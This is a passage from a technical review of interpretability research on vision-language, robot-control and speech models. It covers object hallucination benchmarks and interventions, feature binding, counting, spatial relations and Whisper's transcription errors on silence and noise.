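at every layer, but only at text tokens. For example, if v is (1, 0) and y is (3, 4), the result is (0, 4).

Removing one LLaVA-MORE feature associated with "above" lowered accuracy by 15.5 percentage points on questions about spatial relations, but by only 0.1 points on general image questions and 0.9 points on questions about non-spatial relations. Removing features associated with reading text lowered accuracy on that task by an average of 17%. Batra and colleagues evaluated each spatial feature on the examples that activated it most strongly, so the drops overstate its importance for spatial questions in general.

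These causal results show that a VLM uses feature directions derived from a text-only model's dictionary when it answers questions about images. However, the directions had also rotated, so the features may no longer represent exactly what they did before. To test shared use directly, researchers could remove the same direction in the text and image versions of one task and check whether both answers became worse.

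### Robot-control models

Some robots use a VLM to process camera images and a written instruction, and a second network, the action expert, to produce movements. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two such systems, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on 10,000 moments from recordings of ten simulated tasks. They altered the instruction, for example by changing "left" to "right", patched activations from the original instruction back into the action expert, and measured how closely the predicted movement matched the recorded one. Both systems responded strongly to reversed directions and to a missing instruction, but comparatively little to more abstract wording or to the name of an object that was not in the scene. The effects in GR00T N1.7 were mainly in the early layers where the action expert attends to the VLM's output, while those in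 π0.5 were in the earliest layers and some later ones. A faster method that estimates patching effects from gradients was accurate for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5. The experiments show where the instruction influences the movement, but they don't show whether the system interprets it correctly. The weak response to the names of absent objects suggests that the systems rely partly on the camera images, which may be enough to distinguish only ten tasks.

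## Objects that vision-language models invent

Object hallucination occurs when a VLM describes an object that is not in the image, such as a microwave in a kitchen that has none. When a model answers correctly, information about an object travels from the visual tokens to the last position, often through the question's tokens. The error could arise at several points on this route, or it could come mostly from the language model's priors.

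### CHAIR and POPE

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which compares the objects in a caption with the object labels and human captions of a COCO photograph. It has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with an invented object / all captions

If a caption mentions a cat, a bed, a book, a chair and a clock, and the image has no clock, CHAIRᵢ is 1/5 = 0.2. A caption that mentions only the cat scores 0, because CHAIR does not penalize omissions. It also covers only COCO's 80 object categories, so an invented lamp would not count.

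*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) criticized CHAIR for depending on the wording of the instruction and favouring short captions. It proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which uses questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The usual setup, described in *Nullu* (2024), has six questions for each of 500 photographs, and half of the questions name an absent object. The absent objects are chosen at random, from those common in the dataset, or, in the adversarial version, from those that often appear with the objects in the photograph.

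POPE does not test which objects a model would mention unprompted, and a general tendency to say "yes" or "no" affects the score. Some of its labels are also wrong. *RePOPE* (2025) found more errors among questions labelled "yes" than among those labelled "no", and correcting the labels changed the ranking of models. Many models now answer over 90% of each kind of question correctly, so *DASH* (2025) offers a harder test, built from images that had already misled several models.

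### Subtracting an object from the visual tokens

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used the logit lens to look for invented objects in the visual tokens. For an object o, they defined the model's internal confidence as

c(o) = max over l and i of softmax( U hₗ(i) )ₒ

where hₗ(i) is visual token i after layer l, and U is the output layer. This is the highest probability that any visual token gives to the object's name in any layer. For a photograph of a man and a girl on a horse, LLaVA-1.5 also mentioned a dining table. The confidence was 96.3% for "horse" and 2.4% for "dining table".

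The researchers tested how well this number separates real from invented objects in captions of 5,000 COCO photographs. The AUC, the probability that a random real object scores higher than a random invented one, was 0.83 for InstructBLIP and 0.68 for LLaVA-1.5. The probability the model had assigned to the word was almost useless, with AUCs of 0.55 and 0.47.

They then tried to remove objects from the captions by editing the visual tokens. To get a direction t for an object, they passed its name through the language model and took the activation of the last token at a chosen layer. They replaced each visual token k that had a positive dot product with t by

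k′ = k − α · (k · t / |t|²) · t

With α = 1, this is the projection that Batra and colleagues used to remove features. If t lies along the first coordinate, the projection turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). Dividing by |t|² allows t to have any length.

Removing one object at a time eliminated 83% of invented objects from InstructBLIP's captions and 86% from LLaVA-1.5's, but only 16% and 7% of real objects. When the researchers removed all the invented objects in an image together, 74% disappeared from InstructBLIP's captions and 73% from LLaVA-1.5's. The total number of invented objects fell by only 41% and 23%, so the new captions must have contained other inventions. The number of real objects hardly changed.

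These tests used human labels to decide what to remove. In a more realistic test on 500 photographs, the researchers removed every object whose internal confidence was below a threshold. The number of invented objects fell by 25.7% in InstructBLIP (from 564 to 419) and by 23.8% in LLaVA-1.5 (from 583 to 444). Both reductions are relative to beam search, which keeps several candidate captions while writing. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, produced 532 invented objects in LLaVA-1.5, so the reduction relative to greedy decoding is only about 17%.

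The low confidences suggest that most invented objects do not come from visual tokens that clearly represent them. It is less clear why the edit works. For LLaVA-1.5, α was 3.5, which would turn (3, 4) into (−7.5, 4). The visual tokens then point away from the object's direction, and the model may treat this as evidence that the object is absent. The edit could suppress a word even if it did not originally come from the visual tokens.

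### Expectations that override the image

A language model trained on many descriptions of kitchens will give a high probability to a microwave being in one. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared LLaVA-1.5's answer probabilities on POPE with those its language model gave without the image. The KL divergence between the two, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.46 for wrong answers and 1.20 for correct ones, so the image evidently had less influence on the wrong answers.

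They also tested whether LLaVA's image encoder, CLIP, had detected the objects. On the questions LLaVA got wrong, comparing CLIP's image embedding with the text "A photo of a [object]" gave the right answer 83% of the time. Ren and colleagues concluded that the language model was mainly responsible. However, their precision and recall figures imply that about 82% of these errors were missed objects, not invented ones. When the object was absent, CLIP was right only about 15% of the time. The test therefore gives little evidence that the encoder isn't responsible for invented objects.

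Testing whether context causes a model to invent an object requires changing the context while keeping the object absent. In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated altered images to measure how much models are influenced by which objects usually appear together, and found that the models they tested were susceptible to varying degrees. In *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026), models reliably rejected random absent objects but tended to accept plausible ones, especially when the instruction assumed they were there.

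### Attention that fades as the text grows

*HaloProbe* (2026) found that the difference in image attention between invented and real objects largely disappears after controlling for a word's position and whether the caption has already mentioned the object. This weakens the case that low image attention could explain invented objects. *Watch Closely* (2025) notes that the share of image information falls as a model writes more text. If a model tends to invent objects late in its captions, when it attends less to the image for every word, the average image attention for invented objects will be low even if attention plays no part in the error.

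*Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic difference in attention to the image between words for real objects and words for invented ones in layers 20 to 27 of LLaVA-1.5, where object words attend most to the image. The visual tokens that received the most attention usually decoded to the object's name when the object was real, but not when the model had invented it.

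Increasing attention to the image can still reduce errors. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, an earlier method that does this, PAI, lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with an invented object from 49.8% to 29.8%. PAI also contrasts the output with that of a run without the image, so the added attention may not explain the whole reduction. Even if it does, extra attention could compensate for errors that a lack of attention did not cause.

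### Heads and layers that promote the wrong word

Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, looked for attention heads in LLaVA-1.5 that attend less to the image around invented words. They tested the candidates by removing them and measuring how the probability of those words changed, then selected 32 heads. Intervening on these heads reduced hallucination.

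In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) applied activation patching to five newer VLMs, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, using 1,000 adversarial POPE questions per model. After adding noise to all the visual tokens, they restored the original output of one attention layer or MLP at a time and measured the effect on the answer. Some components mattered more when the model had answered correctly, and others when it had invented an object.

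Scaling down the components associated with errors reduced false "yes" answers by 40 to 76%, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. Scaling down random components did not help in any of the three models tested. This is good evidence that the chosen components contribute to the errors, though some absolute changes were small. In LLaVA-1.6, the error rate fell from 5.0% to 3.0%, a difference of at most eight answers in a test of 400 questions.

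Neither study shows that these components copy words from the text. Liu and colleagues also found that components that normally support the right answer support the wrong one during a hallucination, and took this as a sign that expectations had altered the visual representations. But the restored activations come from a run in which the model gave the wrong answer, so they would probably push towards that answer whatever caused the error.

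### Details the encoder did not record

A small or blurred object may leave too little information in the visual tokens for any later layer to identify it. Wang and colleagues tested the role of unclear regions by masking the patches that an invented word attended to most, then generating the caption again. Sometimes the word disappeared, as when a round, ceramic-looking area had led to "bowl". In other cases, such as a "microwave" in a kitchen, the word remained and its attention moved to other patches. Across 500 images, the word disappeared about twice as often as it remained. A word can also disappear because the new caption happens to describe the image differently, so the ratio would be easier to interpret alongside results from masking random patches.

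In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found evidence that information about an object's presence is often available inside the model. They trained linear probes to predict whether the object was really there, using POPE questions to which LLaVA-1.5 had answered "yes". The probes succeeded from layer 8 onwards, before the wrong answer formed at about layer 12. However, POPE's questions about absent objects often name common ones, so a probe could gain some accuracy from the object's name alone.

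### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could take photographs of kitchens with a microwave, edit the microwave out of each, and keep the pairs in which the model mentions it both times. The explanations predict different results for the edited photographs:

| Explanation | Test | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | Train a probe on the encoder's outputs for other pairs | The probe cannot tell the two photographs apart |
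| Expectations | Replace the rest of the kitchen with another room | The word disappears, although the probe succeeds |
| Fading attention | Raise image attention to its level at the start of the caption | The word disappears mainly when it came late |
| Copying from text | Patch in head outputs from a run without "kitchen" in the earlier text | A few heads remove the word, and random heads do not |

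The probe might detect traces of the editing, so the experiment would also need pairs with a different object edited out. More than one prediction could be correct, because copying by a few attention heads is one way for expectations to override the image.

### Decoding methods and the greedy baseline

Contrastive decoding tries to cancel the language model's expectations without locating them. It runs the model on the real image and on a damaged version, such as one covered in noise, and combines the scores for each word:

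score = 2 · score(real image) − score(damaged image)

Suppose "bowl" scores 3.0 with the real image and 2.0 with the damaged one, while "microwave" scores 3.2 and 3.4. The combined scores are 4.0 for "bowl" and 3.0 for "microwave", so "bowl" ranks higher.

Bendre and colleagues found that the method does not work this way. In LLaVA-1.5, contrasting with a noisy image raised the scores of 66.5% of invented object words and 61.1% of real ones. When they replaced the difference between the two scores with random numbers of similar size, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. The share was 50.0% with greedy decoding, which also outperformed the contrastive methods on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.

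The earlier gains from contrastive methods came largely from comparing them with random sampling. These methods include a filter that excludes unlikely words, which makes sampling more like greedy decoding. On POPE, *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) found that these methods simply shifted answers towards "yes". Bendre and colleagues did not test Ren and colleagues' method, which subtracts the scores the model gives without an image. Its reported gain of up to 6.45 points for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE needs the same controls.

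### The cost in correct detail

Other interventions reduced invented objects compared with greedy decoding or beam search. The starting rates in the table come from different images and settings, so they cannot be compared across rows.

| Intervention | Model | Captions with an invented object | Share of real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting directions (Jiang and colleagues) | LLaVA-NeXT | 23.8% → 17.2% | 63.1% → 63.1% |
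| Subtracting directions (Jiang and colleagues) | Cambrian-1 | 9.2% → 6.6% | 53.3% → 53.3% |
| Changing 32 heads (Sandhu and colleagues) | LLaVA-1.5 | 37.0% → 23.0% | 78% → 70% |
| Masking and altered decoding (Wang and colleagues) | LLaVA-1.5 | 32.0% → 14.7% | 51.0% → 51.2% |

Sandhu and colleagues combined a small trained adapter with a controller that acts while the model writes. Part of their improvement may come from captions that mention fewer objects overall. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by intervening only when the attended visual tokens did not decode to the word the model was about to write. They masked those patches, and if the word persisted, they added the scores decoded from the most attended token. Their method also helped on Qwen2-VL, where it reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 31.4% to 24.0%, but PAI did nearly as well, at 24.7%.

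Counting real objects does not measure every harmful effect of an intervention. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that suppressing a model's expectations can remove a useful inference when an image is ambiguous. It recommends also testing whether the model can still decline a question that the image does not answer.

Liu and colleagues tested whether their edits, with the same settings, also reduced errors on AMBER, a benchmark that also covers attributes and relations. Errors about whether objects exist fell by 10 to 42% in four of the five models, and errors about relations fell by 36 to 47% in three. Errors about attributes, such as colour, fell in only two. The larger InternVL3 model improved considerably on POPE but only a little on AMBER.

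They also tried removing a single direction from each component, the average difference between its activations during hallucinations and during correct answers. This did not reduce errors in any of the three models tested. Jiang and colleagues' edit does not conflict with this result, because it uses a different direction for each object rather than one for hallucination in general.

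## Binding, counting and spatial relations

A VLM can detect everything in an image and still describe it wrongly, by giving one object's colour to another. Suppose an image contains a red square and a blue circle. If a model represents the image by adding up one direction for each property, the result is

red + square + blue + circle

If a model represents a scene only as the sum of its colour and shape features, a blue square and a red circle give the same sum as a red square and a blue circle. To tell the two scenes apart, the model must also record which colour goes with which shape. Psychologists and neuroscientists, who first studied this difficulty in people, call it the binding problem.

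A model with a separate unit for every combination of colour and shape would avoid binding errors, but it would need 100 units instead of 20 for ten colours and ten shapes, and nothing it learned about red squares would carry over to red circles. Because such a model would avoid these errors, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* that binding errors are indirect evidence that a model represents colour and shape separately.

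### Errors in crowded scenes

A word-order test for CLIP pairs an image with two captions that contain the same words, such as "a red square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a red circle". A model that ignores word order can only guess. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) cites several studies that found weaknesses of this kind, including Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), who compared the models' behaviour to a "bag of words", an unordered collection of words. A low score does not show whether the image encoder or the text encoder lost the pairing of colours with shapes.

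Campbell and colleagues tested four VLMs current in 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, on a search task from psychology. When the target was the only green shape among red ones, every model was always right, even with 50 other shapes. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added. The number of objects alone cannot explain the drop, because it had no effect in the easier version.

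The researchers also asked the models to list every object in a scene. In each scene, they counted the sets of three objects that could lead a model to combine features wrongly. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle could lead it to report a yellow X. The more of these sets a scene contained, the more errors the models made. In another task, splitting the objects across several images raised GPT-4v's accuracy at naming all their properties from 85% to 100%. Because these models are closed, the experiments could not show where inside them the errors arise.

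### Whether two patches belong to one object

An image encoder that groups the patches of each object has done part of the work, since the colour and shape in one group belong together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to decide from the activations x and y of two patches whether both belong to the same object. Their best probe calculated

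p = σ( (W₁x) · (W₂y) + b )

where W₁, W₂ and b are learned and σ turns the result into a probability. The multiplication matters. Suppose patches of one object have the value 1 and patches of another have −1. The product is 1 for any two patches of the same object and −1 otherwise. The sum is 2 or −2 for the same object and 0 for different ones, so no single threshold on the sum separates the cases.

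On photographs, the probe was right for 90.2% of pairs in the large DINOv2 model, 84.2% in an ImageNet classifier, 82.9% in CLIP and 76.3% in MAE, a ViT trained to fill in hidden patches. Always answering "different" would have been right for 72.6% of pairs. In a test image with several red cars, DINOv2's middle layers separated the cars, while its later layers increasingly grouped them together.

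Li and colleagues then took the part of the activations that the probe uses and shuffled it among the patches of each image. The overlap between predicted and true outlines of individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. This drop suggests that the grouping information is useful, but they had assumed that the probe cleanly separates grouping from other properties. If it does not, the shuffling also damaged information about those properties.

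The average accuracy hides a strong effect of distance. According to *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026), the probability that a probe groups two patches of one object falls roughly as

P(d) = c + a · exp(−d/r)

where d is the distance between the patches and a, c and r are constants. With made-up values of c = 0.3, a = 0.6 and r = 5 patches, the probability is 0.90 for very close patches, 0.52 at five patches and 0.31 at 20. Grouping is therefore weaker across large objects. A second, weaker part of the signal does not fade with distance but follows the object's class, which would explain why the probes tend to merge two objects of the same kind.

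Nearby patches also tend to look alike and to share an outline. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the outline. They trained probes on images of two identical blobs, 5 to 12 pixels apart, then tested the probes on new images with each blob's patches rotated or rearranged. This broke the outline but kept the colours and the general location. Across seven ViTs, the best accuracy was 90 to 99% on intact blobs and 81 to 87% on broken ones, where chance was about 50%. An intact outline seems to help, but most of the above-chance accuracy remains without it. The drop may also overstate the outline's effect, because the probes were not trained on broken blobs.

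Tartaglini and Lepori also found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that attend more to a neighbouring patch when the outline continues into it. Replacing the outputs of five such heads with their averages usually harmed the probes more on intact blobs than on broken ones, in at least one layer of each model. They call this result somewhat preliminary. MAE reached 99.0% on the intact blobs, so its low score on photographs does not mean it cannot group patches at all.

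### Position as an index

The language model still has to retrieve the right colour for the right object. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) propose in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that Qwen2-VL does this with position IDs, vectors that represent an object's place in the image regardless of what the object is. The model first finds the object's position, then uses it to look up the object's properties.

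In one image, a red square is on the left and a blue circle is on the right. The model must continue the caption "This is an image with a red square and a", and the correct answer is "blue". In a second image, the objects are swapped, but the correct answer is still "blue". The researchers copied the outputs of single attention heads at the last token from the run on the second image into the run on the first. If a head's output represents the circle's colour, the answer should stay the same. If it represents the circle's position in the second image, "left", the model should give the colour of the object on the left of the first image, "red", which is wrong for both images.

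Copying the outputs of heads in layers 18 to 21 shifted the model's answer towards "red". Heads in layers 21 to 27 had little to do with position, but copying their outputs from an image with a different second object shifted the answer to that object's colour.

A further experiment changed the index directly. An attention head compares a query with a key for each image patch and takes most of its information from the patches whose keys match best. Assouel and colleagues calculated D, the average difference between the keys at positions A and B over many images, and used it to exchange the two positions:

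K′_A = K_A + D

K′_B = K_B − D

For example, if the position part of the key is (1, 0) at A and (0, 1) at B, then D is (−1, 1), and the edit swaps the two. When asked for the colour of the shape at A, the model should then name the colour of the shape at B. With edits in layers 21 to 28, it did so in 93 to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of positions. This result is strong evidence that the model uses position to find objects in these layers, at least in neat grids of four simple shapes.

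The index becomes less distinct when objects share colours and shapes. In a grid of 16 objects, the model named the missing object correctly in 79% of cases when the objects were very different, but in only 59% when they were similar. Replacing the activation at the last position in layer 18 with an average from images of very different objects, with the missing object in the same location, raised accuracy on similar objects to 70%. This edit in effect supplies the missing object's location, so it would help regardless of what had made the location unclear. Nearly half of the gap remained, which points to further errors in the lookup or in the visual tokens.

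The weak index appears in the language model, but its cause may lie earlier, in the image encoder. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes most of the information about the order of objects to the image encoder and a smaller part to the language model. Strengthening these representations corrected some binding failures on natural images. Models can also use content, rather than position, as an index. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), a model trained only on text found items by their place in a list, while a version also trained on images found them mostly by their content, even when the input was text.

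### Counting

Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, asked three VLMs to count between one and ten objects in computer-generated images:

| Model | Black dots | Coloured polygons | Realistic objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 24.1% | 33.3% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 76.1% | 53.7% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 73.2% | 70.3% | 88.8% |

The two Qwen models were off by at most one for over 95% of the dot images, so they had a good estimate of the number but not an exact count.

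If a model counts objects one by one, some activation should contain a running total. Che and colleagues credit Hasani and colleagues (2025) with finding that counting information builds up from token to token, because each token can attend only to earlier ones. In an image encoder, where every patch can attend to every other, the total can spread more widely. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes an experiment on a ViT fine-tuned to count, in which researchers copied one object's middle-layer activation from a two-object image into the matching token of a one-object image. The prediction changed from 1 to 2, so the token for a single object contained information about the total.

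Che and colleagues traced how a count moves through the layers of Qwen2.5-VL. They made pairs of images with the same layout but different numbers of dots, such as three and five, and copied activations from the model's run on one image into its run on the other. Before layer 15, copying the visual tokens' activations often changed the answer to the number of dots in the source image. From layer 15 this effect fell sharply, while the effect of copying the last prompt token's activations rose to a peak at layer 23. The experiment shows at which layers the count reaches the position that produces the answer, but not that the model counted the dots one by one, because the researchers replaced all the visual tokens together.

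Campbell and colleagues found that counting accuracy was very high for up to five objects and dropped sharply from six, much as it does when people count at a glance. Accuracy was lowest when all the objects had the same colour and shape. No property can be assigned to the wrong object in such an image, so the difficulty must be in keeping the objects separate. In Qwen2.5-VL, a two-dimensional plot of the activations showed distinct clusters for one to four dots and overlapping ones for larger numbers. This is consistent with the counting errors, although such plots can distort distances.

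Several studies attribute most counting errors to the language model. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) reports that linear probes could distinguish different numbers of objects early in the image encoders of seven VLMs, and that differences in accuracy were mainly associated with the language models. According to Che and colleagues, *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* (Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues, 2025) attributed the errors to the step from the last layer to the output word. Che and colleagues object that probes are unreliable here. On simple synthetic images, a linear probe can be over 99% accurate before the language model has processed anything, perhaps because the total area of the dots reveals the number.

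*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests counting without probes. A model that had learned to count up to 49 objects in an image never named the right number for 50 to 99, but it still picked the larger of two quantities over 70% of the time. The study concludes that the fault is in naming the number. However, a rough estimate is enough to tell 60 from 80, so the model may not have had an exact number to name.

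Fine-tuning can make models count more accurately. Che and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 8,000 images of dots and polygons, while directing attention to the objects and sharpening the heads they had linked to counting. Accuracy on realistic objects rose from 73.5% to 84.8%, though ordinary fine-tuning alone raised it to 79.8%. *Getting to the Point* (2026) trained models to give each object's coordinates before the total. Counting those coordinates gave the highest accuracy. These models also transferred information from the visual tokens at about the same layer for any number of objects, unlike models trained to give the total directly.

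### Left, right, above and below

Current models can solve the simplest spatial problems. In *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026), LLaVA scored 99.8% on synthetic images of two objects, and InternVL and Pixtral scored 100%. LLaVA scored only 58.6% when given the scene as text. Models still make errors on harder photographs. *SpatiaLab* (2026) found that models recognized simple relations between two objects but failed when they had to combine cues such as perspective, size and occlusion. Large commercial models and small open ones often made the same errors.

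A model can name the wrong spatial relation even when it attends to the right objects. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) examined 55 cases in which a model chose correctly between two spatial words but made a mistake when the question offered a third. Attention stayed on the two objects, and the attention maps for the two questions had an average correlation of 0.978. Misplaced attention could still cause other errors, since the study selected cases in which the model had already answered correctly once.

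There is evidence for faults at each stage. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) traces the left-right distinction in Qwen and InternVL models to the code that marks each patch's position in the image encoder. Mirroring this code without changing the picture's content also made counting worse, so the edit affected more than direction. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) attributes spatial errors to the magnitude of the vectors passed from the encoder to the language model, which overwhelms the position signals in attention. Rescaling the vectors improved spatial reasoning, which places this fault at the connector.

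*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) offers a way to diagnose individual errors. It identifies directions in the activations of object words that represent each object's location. If the location read from these directions is wrong and the model's answer matches it, the later reasoning is probably not at fault. This was the usual pattern in two of the models. Masking parts of the image then helps determine whether the encoder failed or the location became attached to the wrong word.

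### Function vectors for relations

A function vector makes a model perform a task without instructions or examples. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) extracted one for each of several relations from OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL. Their prompts contained four example images, each with the names of two objects in the same relation, such as an object and the one above it. A new image followed with only one object's name, and the model had to work out the relation and name the other object.

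For each attention head, the researchers averaged the output at the last token over many prompts for one relation. They then inserted this average into prompts whose examples showed no consistent relation, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The function vector is the sum of the averages for the ten heads with the largest effects:

v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀

To use it, they added v to the activation of the last token in a middle layer, in a prompt with no examples.

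On synthetic images of unfamiliar objects, Qwen3-VL scored 21.3% with four examples and 23.3% with the extracted function vector, both close to the 20% expected from guessing among the five objects in each image. When the researchers adjusted the vector on 1,000 training examples, without changing the model, accuracy rose to 72.2%. The same vector is added for every image, so it cannot contain the location of anything in a particular image. The encoder and connector must already have supplied that information, and the model had mainly failed to infer from the examples which relation to use. OpenFlamingo reached only 13.6% with the adjusted vector, so this explanation may not apply to it.

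Fu and colleagues also combined the vectors, using weighted sums for diagonal relations that had no vector of their own. Suppose an example image shows a lamp above and to the right of a chair. If inserting the vector for "above" or "right of" gives "lamp" a probability of 0.3, and inserting the one for "below" or "left of" gives it 0.1, the weights are 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for the first two vectors and 0.125 for the others. With these sums, Qwen3-VL's accuracy was 45.1%, compared with 28.7% when it received four examples instead.

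## Speech and audio models

Much of the interpretability work on audio concerns Whisper, a family of speech recognition models from OpenAI. When a recording contains only silence or noise, Whisper often outputs words anyway, much as a VLM may describe objects that aren't in an image. Researchers have tested explanations of this error by intervening on the network, whereas most findings about which layer contains which information come from probes alone.

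### From sound to text

Whisper first converts a recording into a spectrogram, a grid showing how strong each band of frequencies is at each moment. In Whisper tiny, the smallest version, the grid has 80 frequency bands and 3,000 time steps, according to *Analysis of Whisper Tiny using Sparse Autoencoders*. The grid always covers 30 seconds, and Whisper pads shorter recordings to that length. Each time step therefore lasts 10 milliseconds.

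A transformer encoder turns the grid into 1,500 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds of audio. As in a ViT, each position can attend to all the others. A second transformer, the decoder, generates the transcript one token at a time, using self-attention to collect information from the tokens generated so far and cross-attention to collect it from the encoder's vectors. Whisper tiny has four encoder layers, while large-v3 has 32 encoder and 32 decoder layers.

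Features of sound vary widely in duration. A "p" may take up a few of the encoder's positions and a word about 25, while an accent lasts the whole recording. Researchers who need one vector per recording often average over time, which can hide brief events. Examining a unit's preferred inputs is also slower than with images, because a person can compare several image crops at a glance but has to listen to sound clips one after another.

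### Neurons for speech sounds

EllenaR (2023), in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, ran 10,000 two-second clips through Whisper tiny and listened to the ones that most activated each neuron, with the sound amplified around the moment of highest activation. In the third encoder layer, 40 of the first 50 MLP neurons received a label. Most labels were speech sounds, such as "m", "th" or "ch", and two were white noise. The first two layers had no features that a listener could recognize.

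Two neurons that seemed to detect a single sound, judging by their strongest clips, also responded to other sounds at lower activations, so they were polysemantic. The labels depend on what one person heard in the clips, and EllenaR did not remove a neuron to see whether Whisper then misheard the matching sound. EllenaR also did not use feature visualization, so features of the chosen clips may have influenced the labels.

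### How local the encoder's attention is

EllenaR also found that encoder positions mostly attend to nearby ones. To test whether Whisper needs more distant information, EllenaR limited each position to the k nearest positions on either side. With k = 75, or 1.5 seconds each way, the transcript of a short clip was recognizable but had lost its opening words. With k = 10, the transcript was empty. The limit applied separately in each of the four layers, so at k = 75 information could still travel up to 300 positions, or six seconds. About four of the six heads in each layer worked normally with a window of ten, and the others carried information further.

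Another experiment replaced 25 of the encoder's final vectors, covering half a second, with vectors from padding. The words "answer hot questions" disappeared from the transcript and the rest stayed the same. Three words usually take longer than half a second, so the edit may have affected some speech outside the window. But the result is causal evidence that, at least in this clip, the decoder takes each word from a short stretch of the encoder's output.

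### Sound and context

In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to the decoder of Whisper large-v3, using 600 utterances in six languages. The probability of the token that Whisper finally chose stayed low until about layer 20, then rose sharply. From about layer 25, the other leading candidates sounded more like the chosen token. The readings from the earliest layers are doubtful, because the lens gave some token a probability of about 1 at layer 1, and this high probability disappeared in the next layers.

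Whisper's decoder has learned something about which words follow each other, although it was trained only on speech with transcripts. When EllenaR gave Whisper tiny a padded input with no sound and supplied the first word, the decoder favoured words that commonly come next. This knowledge can override the sound. Glazer and colleagues made 700 synthetic recordings in which an unlikely word sounded like a likelier one, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote the likelier word in 153 of them.

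To find the source of these errors, the researchers mixed a component's activation a with its activation for white noise:

a′ = (1 − α) · a + α · a(noise)

This restored the spoken word in 136 of the 153 cases. Changes to the encoder restored it in 130 cases and changes to the decoder in 126. Glazer and colleagues concluded that the encoder also contains expectations based on context. That is plausible, since the encoder's attention can reach neighbouring words. However, if "lice" and "rice" had nearly equal scores, almost any disturbance could change the result. Applying the same edits to correctly transcribed sentences would show how often they replace a right word with a wrong one.

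Probes give weaker support for the same conclusion. Glazer and colleagues trained probes to distinguish categories of spoken words, such as fruits and clothing, and average accuracy reached 85.6% in the last encoder layer. But the probes may have relied partly on sound, because words in a category can sound alike. Many country names do, and countries were the easiest category to recognize.

They also passed the activations of earlier encoder layers directly to the decoder, a method they call the encoder lens. Up to about layer 22, Whisper mostly output nothing or only punctuation. Layers 20 to 27 sometimes produced fluent but wrong sentences. For a passage that began "Yes, I need repose", layer 26 gave "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." From layer 27, the decoder often repeated itself. Only the last two layers gave correct transcripts.

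These results depend on the decoder as well as the encoder. Qwen2-Audio, a language model that takes in audio, uses the same encoder with a different decoder. In one Spanish example, it transcribed nearly the whole passage from layer 30, where Whisper's repetitions were most common. The encoder's activations can therefore contain most of the words by that layer, and Whisper's decoder may repeat itself because it was never trained on activations from intermediate layers. Qwen2-Audio failed differently with earlier layers, writing "Kids are talking by the door" at least once for 390 of 400 recordings, probably because it had memorized the sentence from a dataset of emotional speech.

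### Words written over silence and noise

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested Whisper large-v3 on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of an empty room. The model produced words for 61.9% of the clips and at least a punctuation mark for all of them. For music, it produced words 97.0% of the time. Zolkepli attributes this to the decoder, which continues with likely text when there is little evidence of speech. Some of Whisper's training data may also have paired noise with unrelated text.

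Two studies reduced hallucinations in Whisper large-v3 by changing different parts of the model. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) masked self-attention heads in the decoder. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) changed SAE features in the encoder. Both studies used UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 short clips of city sounds, and also measured the percentage of words Whisper got wrong on clear speech.

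| Intervention | Errors on city sounds | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Masking heads 1, 6 and 11 (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% → 24.10% | 2.12% → 3.57% |
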